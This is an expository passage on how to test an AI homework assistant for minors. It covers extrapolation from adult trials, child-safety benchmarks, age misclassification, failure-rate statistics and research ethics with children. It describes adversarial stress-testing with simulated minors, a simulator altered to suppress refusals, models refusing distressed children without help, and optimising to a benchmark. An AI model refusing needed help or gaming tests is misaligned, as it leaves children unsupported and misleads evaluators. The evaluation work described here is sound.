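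Some of the most important outcomes are the hardest to define. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted understood wellbeing as the ability to cope with frustration, form an identity among peers and think independently. No questionnaire can measure all of that in 12 weeks, so the operator has to measure something narrower, such as time with friends, and accept that it may miss part of the harm.

### How drug regulators reuse adult evidence

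Testing all these endpoints on minors would be slow, expensive and sometimes unnecessary. Drug regulators faced the same problem and developed extrapolation, which uses adult evidence to draw conclusions about minors when the two groups are similar enough. The FDA first proposed this in 1994 for a drug's effectiveness, according to *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* (2026). The international standard is now the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common drug development standards, and the FDA has adopted the same text.

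Under the guideline, a company begins with three comparisons between adults and the minors it wants to treat:

- **The disease.** Does it have the same causes, symptoms and course in both groups?
- **The drug's action.** Does the body absorb, break down and excrete the drug in the same way, and does the drug act on the same target? If babies lack a certain receptor for their first six months, a drug that acts only on that receptor will do nothing for them.
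- **The response.** Does the same amount of drug in the blood produce the same improvement, and can researchers measure the improvement in the same way? Walking distance in six minutes is a good endpoint for an adult with a weak heart and a useless one for a baby.

The company then lists what it still does not know and designs studies to fill those gaps. Regulators used to classify the outcome as full, partial or no extrapolation. E11A drops these categories because similarity is a matter of degree and the quality of the evidence varies, but they are still a useful shorthand for the kind of study needed. According to *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*, if the company is highly confident that the disease and response are similar in children and adults, it may only have to find the dose that gives children the blood level known to work in adults. If the disease is similar but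 the response is uncertain, it has to study how children respond to different doses. If confidence is low, it generally needs proper controlled trials in children.

Drugs for partial-onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, are the best-known success of extrapolating from adults to children. Strong evidence indicates that these seizures are similar in both groups and that the same blood level gives a similar response. An FDA guidance document listed in *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes* accepts full extrapolation of effectiveness to patients aged 2 and older. Suppose a drug controls seizures in adults at 10 mg per kilogram per day, and a 5-year-old clears it one and a half times as fast per kilogram. The child then needs 15 mg per kilogram per day to reach the same blood level. The company has to confirm that level in children,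 but it does not have to give some of them a placebo and wait for seizures. The method depends on comparing blood levels in children and adults, which doctors did not do with chloramphenicol.

Regulators occasionally go further. They approved adalimumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, for adolescents with the painful skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa without any trial in that age group, because the disease is rare at that age. Support for the approval came mostly from computer modelling, according to *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (2026).

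Until recently, regulators generally refused to extrapolate safety from adults to minors. E11A now allows it to some degree, but a company still has to ask whether minors could suffer harms that adults cannot. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow children's growth. No adult trial, however large, could have discovered this, because adults have stopped growing. If chatbots impair the learning of social skills, adult trials could miss that harm because most adults have already learned those skills.

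### How often expectations about children were wrong

Experts have a mixed record of predicting what works in children, which makes reusing adult evidence riskier. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that pediatric studies sometimes support and sometimes contradict expectations about a drug's effectiveness, safety and behaviour in the body.

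The most quoted figure comes from *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* (Wharton and colleagues, 2014), which examined drugs whose makers had earned six extra months of market protection by studying them in children at the FDA's request. According to U.S. Pharmacist, companies completed such studies for 189 drugs between 1998 and 2012, and 108 of these (57%) gained a new or wider approved use in children. For another 78 (41%), the studies did not establish that the drug worked. The remaining three had no effectiveness trials.

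Domingues and colleagues repeat the figure of 78 drugs, describe them as drugs for which "pediatric labeling was not established", and call this a failure rate of 42%. That wording is misleading because the FDA added pediatric information to the labels of 173 of the 189 drugs, so at least 65 labels gained information without gaining a new use. It is useful for a doctor to learn from a label that a drug failed to help children in a trial. The 42% is correct if one leaves out the three drugs without effectiveness trials.

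"Not established" also does not mean that the drug does not work in children, because a trial of an effective drug can fail if it enrolls too few patients, uses too low a dose or measures the wrong endpoint. Wharton and colleagues found that the type of disease and the year influenced the results. Children's biology does not change from one year to the next, so some failures presumably had to do with which drugs companies chose to study and how they designed the trials.

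Newer figures show a lower failure rate so far, but they are incomplete. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025) covers 117 recently approved drugs with required pediatric studies due by the end of 2024. By then, 64 had new pediatric information on their labels: a first pediatric approval for 45, a wider age range for 12, and a lack of safety and effectiveness for 7. The other 53 had no new information yet. Negative findings took 8.3 years on average to reach the label, compared with 5.7 years for new approvals. Depending on the results for those 53 drugs, the eventual share of failures could lie anywhere from 6% to about half.

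The FDA thought these drugs promising enough to request studies, and companies thought the studies worth the cost, but for about four in ten of the drugs in the older group, the studies did not show that they worked in children. Even a confident expectation that a product will work in children is therefore weak evidence that it will, though none of these percentages is a forecast for chatbots.

### What the adult chatbot trials found

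The adult results most relevant to extrapolating to a 14-year-old come from three randomized trials, all of which concern loneliness and attachment rather than homework. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, and its authors include OpenAI staff. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested the companion chatbot Replika. The third trial took place at the University of British Columbia and is described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

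| Trial | Participants | What chance decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, Liu and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open-ended topics | No significant differences between the assigned conditions |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
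| UBC Psychology | 296 first-semester students, two weeks | A supportive chatbot, an unfamiliar fellow student or a one-sentence journal | Only texting with the student reduced loneliness |

None of the trials found that a chatbot made people more or less lonely than the alternative did. For a company that wants to sell companionship to teenagers, this is a more basic problem than any difference between adults and minors. A drug company extrapolates a benefit it has already demonstrated in adults, but a chatbot company that wanted to claim relief from loneliness would have no such benefit from these trials to extrapolate.

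The results are less useful as evidence of safety. In the Replika trial, 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group stayed to the end. Groups of that size give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). If the chatbot raised loneliness by that much, the average user would be lonelier than two-thirds of the comparison group. An increase of 0.2 standard deviations might still matter across thousands of users, but the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

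The trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues was much larger, but every participant used ChatGPT. It can therefore show whether voice was better or worse than text, but not whether either was better than not using ChatGPT. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage faded among heavy users. In the October 2025 version, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, so claims that the trial shows voice is good for lonely people rely on the earlier abstract.

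The finding that remains in the newer version is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. This finding, which journalists and campaigners often repeat, does not show that heavy use does harm, because participants were not randomly assigned an amount of use and lonely people may simply have talked more. The same caution applies to a year-long study of more than 2,000 people by the laboratory that ran the trial in British Columbia. 404 Media reports that the study linked heavier chatbot use with more loneliness. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to change the amount of use, for example by giving a random half of participants a daily limit.

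Guingrich and Graziano also looked at anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings to a machine. Participants who anthropomorphized Replika more reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, which Guingrich and Graziano suggest may be cause for concern. But these participants mostly described the effect as more helpful. The separate questionnaire on social health showed no such link. People who saw Replika as more human may just have been more enthusiastic about it in every answer.

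The evidence on dependence is reassuring up to a point. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot, while 40 of 65 from the word-game group had kept playing. But the researchers paid participants, set them a daily task and asked them not to disclose sensitive information to the chatbot. Those conditions poorly represent use by someone who opens an app at midnight because they have nobody else to tell. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial with 149 people, in which those who chatted daily about personal matters became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Researchers therefore need to decide before a study begins whether they are measuring attachment or dependence.

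The trial in British Columbia is the most useful one for choosing endpoints. Its chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after writing in their journals. Yet their loneliness did not fall over the two weeks. If the researchers had measured only mood after each conversation, Sam would have looked like a success. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that the students needed a chance to give support as well as receive it. That explanation is reasonable, but the trial did not test it. The researchers stress that they did not find Sam harmful, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated people than for students surrounded by other students.

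### Which results carry over to a 14-year-old

The three comparisons in the European Medicines Agency's guideline work fairly well for chatbots if a person's need takes the place of the disease. When applied to these trials, they give little support for extrapolating from adults to minors.

Minors and adults have different needs. The average participant in the Replika trial was 34. First-semester students are much closer in age to 14-year-olds, but their loneliness often comes from leaving home, whereas most 14-year-olds live with their families and see the same classmates every day. The questionnaires would also have to change, because the social health scale in the Replika trial covers how people feel about their relationship with a spouse or significant other.

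The products differ too. Fang, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model, and the invented homework assistant will run on a newer model with different instructions. None of the trials randomly switched memory on or off, so they provide no evidence about the effects of memory, one of the assistant's main features. A doctor can also prescribe the dose that worked in adults, but testing 10 minutes of use a day in a trial does not limit how long a 14-year-old will use the assistant at home.

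Adolescents probably differ most from adults in how they respond to an assistant, for the developmental reasons above. A finding that adults did no worse with an engaging voice than with text is therefore only a reason to test a voice with adolescents. The same goes for the finding that adults easily gave up Replika. The comparison with a human partner may apply better to adolescents, because it concerns the design of a study. A company that claims to relieve adolescents' loneliness should have to compare its product with a cheap alternative, such as pairing them up to text each other.

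Adult evidence is much more useful for outcomes that depend almost entirely on the assistant rather than the person using it. If the invented assistant solves 98% of a set of algebra problems correctly when an adult types them in, it will solve about 98% when a 14-year-old types in the same words. The operator can rely on that result almost entirely, as long as it has not changed the model. The same is true of technical questions about privacy, such as whether a deleted conversation can resurface. The operator still has to check how the assistant handles messages as 14-year-olds really write them, with missing information, slang and photographs of half a worksheet. This gap in the evidence is fairly small, and the operator can examine much of it with benchmarks and simulated students before any minor uses the product.

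Adult tests predict how often an assistant will make errors with minors better than they predict how much harm those errors will do. An accountant given a wrong formula may notice that the result looks odd, but a student seeing the formula for the first time will probably learn it wrong. Adult tests are partly informative about replies on self-harm, sex or dieting. They can reveal that an assistant gives dangerous instructions, which is unacceptable at any age, but they cannot show that a reply suitable for an adult, such as frank advice on cutting calories, is suitable for a 13-year-old.

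An assistant's effects on learning, loneliness, dependence and social development are determined mostly by the student. Adults are a poor substitute for minors in studies of learning, because they usually choose to study and already have habits that adolescents are still forming. For dependence and social development, adult results can help researchers decide what to measure and can reveal some dangers, but a good result in adults should not count as evidence of safety for minors.

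Where adults and adolescents are similar enough, E11A strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials or studying them in parallel, so that they do not have to wait years for their own. An operator could do this when testing how clear an explanation is or how easy the assistant is to use by voice. However, a combined average can hide a poor result among the adolescents. Suppose a trial enrols 900 adults and 100 adolescents, and the assistant raises the adults' test scores by 5 points but lowers the adolescents' by 5. The average across the trial is still a gain of 4 points. The operator would need to plan a separate analysis of the adolescents from the start and enrol enough of them to make it informative.

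## Testing an assistant with simulated children

Testing an assistant on simulated minors is the equivalent of a drug company's laboratory and animal tests. A simulated minor is a language model or human tester playing a child or adolescent in a test conversation. A simulated 13-year-old can describe a plan to kill herself in a thousand ways without anyone being harmed.

Tests with simulated children, like animal studies, are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. If an assistant teaches a simulated 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder, the operator has a problem even if the simulation was unrealistic. A good answer is less conclusive, because a real 13-year-old might have asked the question differently.

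### Writing and scoring the scenarios

An operator can start from published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts or scenarios with a scoring method. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, introduced one for ages 7 to 11 called KIDBench. They looked through public posts on sites such as Reddit where parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask. They then wrote 50 questions of their own in each of ten categories:

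- sexual content and boundaries
- self-harm and mental health
- physical health and safety
- hate and bias
- family, friends and relationships
- online safety and privacy
- aggression and bullying
- moral reasoning
- conduct at school
- harmless requests for information

A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology checked that the scenarios were realistic.

For *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had language models write 500 prompts and asked practitioners to check them. A clinical psychologist rated 73% of the prompts in the clinical categories as very realistic, and the researchers revised the ones the psychologist flagged. A specialist from a centre that helps abused children reviewed the prompts about grooming. Most of *CAREBench*'s twelve categories concern people who want to use an assistant to exploit a child. Tests that only simulate minors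 would miss this risk.

The tester then decides how much the assistant will know about the user's age, and whether to ask one question or hold a conversation. In conversations, a second language model usually plays the child and is given a situation and a goal, such as getting the assistant to explain a phrase that older pupils use. People score the answers carefully but slowly, so most researchers use another language model to do it. KIDBench's judging model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including whether a child would understand it, whether it is kind, and whether it directs the child to a suitable adult when necessary.

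### What KIDBench found

Arif and colleagues put the same questions to 13 models under three conditions. In the first, nothing suggested that a child was asking. In the second, the wording hinted that one was, for example by mentioning a school friend's drawing. In the third, the researchers told the model that it was answering a child aged 7 to 11.

Without any cue, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, depending on the model, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. Every model then scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

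The judging model scored every answer as an answer to a young child, but without cues the models being tested had no way of knowing that, so their low scores are less alarming than they look. An adult who asks how babies are made does not want an answer written for an 8-year-old. The more useful finding is that most models can adapt to children when they are given the age, so an operator that knows its users are minors should always supply it. KORA, a project that publishes child-safety tests of AI, found much the same. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that scores rose by 26 points on average when the tester told the model the child's age, but by only 14 for psychological and emotional safety.

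Some of the failures in KIDBench would matter a great deal in practice. When the models had no cue about age, 83.8% of their answers to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them, about a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe, and only 31% clearly named an adult outside the situation. Factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6% of answers when the wording hinted that the user was a child. Perhaps the models made mistakes while simplifying. The operator of a homework assistant should check for this, since simplifying is most of what the product does.

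Arif and colleagues also ran 100 scenarios as conversations in which the simulated child asked five questions. The quality of the responses often declined as the conversation went on, mainly because the models began to give generic refusals and became less supportive. Harmful content did not generally become more common. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell.

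The headline figure for this decline is a drop of up to 0.959 points from the first answer to the worst of the next four. That measure exaggerates the problem. Even if quality only fluctuated at random, the worst of four scores would usually be lower than the first, by about one standard deviation on average. The average trend across the five answers is a fairer measure. It also showed a decline, steepest in several of the smaller models and close to zero in the stronger ones.

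To compare languages, the researchers translated the questions without age cues into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, especially for small models, while Hindi scores did not differ significantly from English ones. Several stronger models did at least as well in Urdu as in English, so an operator has to test its own model in each language its students use.

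A model can also score well on average and still fail often. In Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a benchmark in 23 languages, the best model averaged 4.02 out of 5 but passed only 38% of the items. A regulator should therefore ask for the share of answers that fail as well as the mean score.

### Earlier benchmarks and newer scores

KIDBench leaves out adolescents, the intended users of the invented homework assistant. Three other benchmarks include them. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers ages from birth to 18. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels for the answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated minors of different ages.

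| Source | Ages | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 0–6, 7–12, 13–18 | 1,283 prompts meant to provoke bad answers, put to 47 models | More interactive models tended to suit the user's age less well |
| Jiao and colleagues | 7–12, 13–17 | 200 prompts meant to provoke bad answers; a six-step scale from firm refusal to encouraging harm | Between 72% and 95% of answers were safe, depending on the model |
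| Murali and colleagues | 6–8, 9–11, 12–14, 15–17 | 1,200 turns of conversation with a language model playing the minor | Average safety was lowest for ages 6–8 (0.715 out of 1) and highest for ages 9–11 (0.797) |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 questions with and without age cues; 100 conversations | Answers improved greatly when the model had the child's age |

The age gap that Murali and colleagues found is uncertain. They report it as 11.5%, although a fall from 0.797 to 0.715 is about 10%. They also weighted the safety dimensions differently for each age band, which may explain some of the gap.

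The choice of prompts also matters. Jiao and colleagues left detailed questions about self-harm out of the set for younger children because they considered such questions unrealistic at that age. KIDBench did include self-harm, and models refused without offering help more often in that category than in any other.

The 2025 scores are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and are now mainly of historical interest. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested seven newer models on CAREBench in 2026. The share of unacceptable answers ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall, but failed 44% of the prompts about emotional dependency. Even Claude Fable 5 failed 26% of the prompts in which a minor used it as a therapist. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

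Newer models are not always safer. According to Herlin, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on KORA's benchmark, and scores fell by roughly 11 points across three consecutive releases of Grok. An operator that replaces the model behind its assistant therefore cannot assume that the old results still hold.

### Testing the whole product

Minors use apps, which add hidden instructions, filters, memory, account settings and parental controls to the underlying model. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a test of 11 apps. A language model chatted through each app's ordinary interface while playing a child of 10 to 12 or an adolescent of 13 to 17, and a judging model gave a failing grade to 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Ten apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. Apps made for schools did better than assistants and companion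 chatbots.

The testers also compared a minor's account with an adult's on features outside the conversation, such as sign-up, settings and privacy policies, for which KORA lists 22 checks. The apps generally looked safer in these checks than in conversation. Some failures would be easy to miss in a transcript. For example, Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been out of service since 2023, and a judging model that read only the answer might well have approved it.

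OpenAI's product for teenagers went through a similar test. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August 2026 launch. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, no alert reached the parent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes conversations of up to an hour with no alert. The institute is part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, and new accounts might not trigger alerts in the same way as established ones. Even so, testing the model alone could not have uncovered this failure, because the alert is a separate part of the product.

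### When the system takes a minor for an adult

Many safeguards for minors work only if the system knows that the user is a minor. ChatGPT's depend partly on the age prediction system that OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder also put the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. If both figures are right, about 12 million minors would have received the adult product. The error rate dates from before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so it may have fallen since.

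Mistaking even a small share of minors for adults can more than triple an assistant's failure rate. Suppose an assistant mishandles 1% of messages about self-harm with its teenage protections on and 20% with them off. If the system takes 12% of minors for adults, the assistant will mishandle 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 3.3%, of minors' messages about self-harm. Nearly three-quarters of these failures will affect minors whom the system took for adults. An operator that tested only correctly labelled accounts would report a failure rate of 1%.

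The system could identify more minors by treating every doubtful account as a minor's, but it would then restrict more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who had been given the teenage version. Suppose one user in ten is a minor, and the system recognises 88% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults. Adults can verify their age to remove the restrictions, but some consider that an invasion of privacy.

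OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so an account may move to the teenage version after its owner has used the adult one. An operator should therefore report both the share of minors it ultimately misses and how long minors typically spend in the wrong version.

People also find it hard to recognise minors from text. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 untrained adults judged 40 deliberately difficult dialogues. They were right 72.6% of the time overall, but only 54.8% on borderline cases, where guessing would score about 50%.

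Age is no easier to judge from speech. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to language models that accept audio. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their responses. Every model judged some recordings to be of someone under 13 at one time and over 18 at another. During the research, a successor replaced one of the models and refused nearly every question about age. An app that relied on the old model would have lost its age check even if its developers had changed nothing, so Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the complete system.

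The operator of the invented homework assistant can avoid much of this problem by leaving the teenage protections on for everyone. It still has to find out how often the assistant fails to recognise a 10-year-old using an older sibling's account, including by voice.

### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

A small test gives little evidence about rare failures, even if every conversation goes well. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at that point, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

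If an assistant passed 500 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence, the operator needs about 300,000 clean tests, or about 474,000 tests if one fails. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,200 turns were too few to detect rare failures. KORA included only four conversations per risk with each app. An app that passed all four could still fail up to 53% of the time (using the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which such small samples require).

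These differences matter at the scale of the invented assistant. About 37,500 students might seek emotional support from it, and if each did so ten times a year, there would be 375,000 such conversations. A failure rate of 0.6% would mean 2,250 dangerous answers, whereas a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about four.

The operator can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on dangerous topics. If students mention suicide in one conversation out of 1,000, a 1% failure rate in those conversations amounts to 1 failure in 100,000 conversations overall, and 300 tests about suicide without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate. But this requires a good estimate of how often the topic comes up. The low overall rate can also make a poor safeguard look good, because a suicidal student would still face a 1% chance of a dangerous answer. For such topics, a regulator should limit the failure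 rate within conversations about the topic.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, and simulated conversations rarely are. A tester might produce 300,000 conversations by writing 1,000 scenarios and having a language model write 300 versions of each. If the assistant handles one version of a scenario well, it will probably handle most of the others well. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is only 0.1, the 300,000 conversations count as about 9,700 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 3,200. If all versions of a scenario always gave the same result, they would count as only 1,000.

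Adding new scenarios therefore helps much more than adding versions of existing ones. Running more tests doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to include, but deliberately choosing harder conversations than students usually have can make the estimate more cautious.

### Whether simulated minors talk like real ones

Arif and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 messages from their simulated child. The judges rated 70% as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike. The researchers had altered the model playing the child to suppress refusals, because it sometimes declined to act out sensitive scenes.

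Murali and colleagues compared their simulated minors with recordings of real children's speech and found no significant difference in sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. This is weak evidence that the simulations are realistic, because a comparison can miss a real difference and children do not type the way they speak. Matching sentence length also does not make a conversation realistic. In one published sample, a simulated 15- to 17-year-old responded to a request for help with fractions as if it were the assistant, and suggested discussing climate change instead. Murali and colleagues also instructed every simulated minor to trust everything the assistant said, but many 16-year-olds would not.

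The best remedy would be to compare the simulations with minors' real messages. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data for this purpose, since outside researchers cannot see what children ask. An operator whose assistant for adults already has adolescent users could make the comparison itself, provided it protected their privacy.

### Whether judging models agree with people

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested their judges against human ratings using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their panel of three judging models reached 0.55 against parents' ratings. Two parents rating the same answers reached 0.52 and disagreed on 22% of them, so the panel agreed with parents about as well as a second parent did.

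The scores warrant caution. All three judging models were also among the models tested, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings made up 70% of the combined score. The researchers chose the weights to match human ratings, but a check by unrelated models would still be worthwhile, given how well Anthropic's models did. The panel also failed any answer that scored 1.7 or more on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst), so GPT-5.4's 58% may include many answers that were only mildly unsuitable.

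The evidence for the other judging models is less clear. Xing and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 with three child psychologists, but they say in one place that a language model did the scoring and in another that experts did. Arif and colleagues did not calibrate their scores against experts' scores.

Errors by the judging model also make rare failures harder to measure. If it misses 20% of dangerous answers, 300,000 tests in which it finds none only rule out a rate above 1 in 80,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, somebody has to read about 3,000 false alarms. An operator should have clinicians rate a random sample of the answers, including ones that passed.

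### Training to the test

A public benchmark loses value once developers optimise for it. KORA describes how the developers of one product, Pebble, revised their model's instructions and ran the benchmark again to confirm the improvement. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but the second run is not an independent test, because the assistant may have improved only on those questions.

Arif and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained a model called KIDLlama on answers that their judging model had approved. KIDLlama's high scores could have reflected the judging model's biases. They therefore asked three people to compare its answers with those of the strongest model in their tests. These reviewers preferred KIDLlama in 162 of 270 comparisons (60%), which suggests that the training did improve its answers.

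Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have kept some prompts unpublished to check whether models have merely adapted to the public ones. An operator could similarly use public benchmarks during development and have an outside tester run unseen scenarios on the finished product. If the product fails and the operator fixes it, the tester needs new scenarios for the retest.

### Refusals that leave a child without help

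An assistant can pass many safety tests by refusing everything. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a dummy model that always apologised and declined, and their judges accepted 99.9% of its answers. CAREBench is not designed to measure excessive refusal, so a good score on it should never be the only evidence for releasing a product to minors.

*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,052 answers from four models, mostly to prompts from benchmarks for minors, and classified 11.6% as refusals and 1.2% as unsafe. Some of the refusals were no doubt correct, since many of the prompts asked for something harmful. But a bare refusal can end the conversation just when an adolescent has asked for help. After a model rewrote the refusals and unsafe answers, refusals fell to 3.75% and unsafe answers to 0.39%, so reducing one did not require accepting more of the other.

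The operator of the hypothetical assistant should pair each dangerous request with a similar one that deserves an answer. A student who asks how to cut herself without anyone noticing should not get instructions, but a student who asks what to do about a friend who cuts herself should get useful advice. The operator can count how often the assistant responds correctly to both requests in a pair, but can't learn from simulated students whether a real one would follow the advice, tell an adult or close the app.

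## The ethics of enrolling minors in studies

Only a study with adolescents can show whether they act on an assistant's advice. But a 14-year-old cannot legally consent to a study as an adult can, and may not fully understand its risks. Someone else has to agree on her behalf, sometimes to a study that puts her at risk mainly for other people's benefit. However, if nobody studies the assistant with adolescents before its release, every student who uses it takes part in an uncontrolled test.

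Medicine has the same problem, and in 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to draw up ethical rules for research on people. In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the commission concluded that banning research with children would leave them exposed to untested practices, such as giving newborns the wrong amount of oxygen. It therefore had to decide how much risk a researcher may impose on a child, for whose benefit and with whose agreement.

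### How parents gave permission at Willowbrook

Much of the debate concerned Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities where hepatitis was widespread. From the 1950s, Saul Krugman and Joan Giles studied the disease there. In one experiment, they injected newly admitted children aged 5 to 10 with gamma globulin, a preparation of protective antibodies. They then fed some of the children hepatitis virus obtained from feces, in doses expected to cause jaundice in half of those exposed.

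Krugman defended the work in *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971), an exchange in a medical journal. He argued that new arrivals would catch hepatitis within 6 to 12 months anyway, that the disease was mild in children and would leave them immune, and that his special unit protected them from other infections at the institution. He also enrolled only children whose parents had given informed consent.

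The parents had little real choice. M. H. Pappworth, a British doctor, replied that they first heard Willowbrook would close because of overcrowding, then learned a week or two later that the hepatitis unit had places for children who joined the research. Some were desperate for a place. Krugman also talked to parents in groups, where, Pappworth pointed out, one enthusiast could sway people who did not want to seem selfish.

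Krugman's other arguments were weaker than they looked. According to Pappworth, a state official had reported that gamma globulin injections had already cut hepatitis at Willowbrook by more than 80%, so infection was hardly inevitable. Nearly 1,000 adults worked there and could have given their own consent, but the published reports did not mention any attempt to recruit them. The disease was also more dangerous than Krugman believed. Bunk's *The Horrors of Hepatitis Research* cites government figures that hepatitis B becomes chronic in 2–6% of infected adults but 30% of infected children and adolescents. Hepatitis B was only one of the viruses at Willowbrook, but nobody knew enough in the 1950s to rule out such a danger.

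Krugman's research produced useful knowledge, including early evidence that doctors could protect people against hepatitis B. But Pappworth argued that an experiment is ethical or unethical when it begins, whatever its later results. That seems right, since the people deciding whether to enrol a child cannot know those results.

### Ramsey and McCormick on research that does not help the child

Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, thought better permission would not have solved the problem. In *The Patient as Person* (1970), he described researcher and subject as partners in a common cause that each must join freely, which a child cannot do. He held that parents may agree to an experimental treatment that could help their sick child, because their duty is to care for the child, but may not volunteer the child for the benefit of others, even if the procedure is harmless. *Non-Therapeutic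 Experimentation on Children* (Byrne, 1979) quotes him as saying that to do so is "to treat a child as not a child".

In a 1974 reply, Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian, argued that parents can consent to an operation for a baby because life and health are good for the baby, who ought to choose them and so presumably would. He argued that people also ought to help others when doing so hardly burdens them, so a child would presumably agree to research that promised considerable benefit to others and involved no discernible risk, notable pain or notable inconvenience. Beyond those limits, McCormick did not think anyone could presume a child's consent.

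The National Commission pointed out that Ramsey's position would forbid a researcher even to watch children play or give them a paper puzzle, however willing they were. Ramsey accepted that some valuable research would not happen, but he thought it better to err on the side of not using people who had not consented.

McCormick's argument has a more basic flaw, because the fact that a person ought to agree to something does not mean they have agreed to it. An adult who ought to donate blood may still refuse. Ramsey objected that the same reasoning would allow researchers to enrol unwilling adults. William May, another theologian whom Byrne discusses, added that a small child has no moral obligations from which to infer consent. And if the child's duty did justify the research, it would be unclear why the parents' permission mattered.

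The Commission reached a conclusion close to McCormick's with a better argument. Parents already make most decisions about their children's lives, and they allow skiing and contact sports, which carry some risk and have uncertain benefits. The comparison with research is imperfect because children usually ski for fun, but it shows that good parents do not limit their children to activities that are safe or good for them. Since parents can misjudge or come under pressure, the Commission also wanted an independent committee to limit the risk, and wanted the child to agree.

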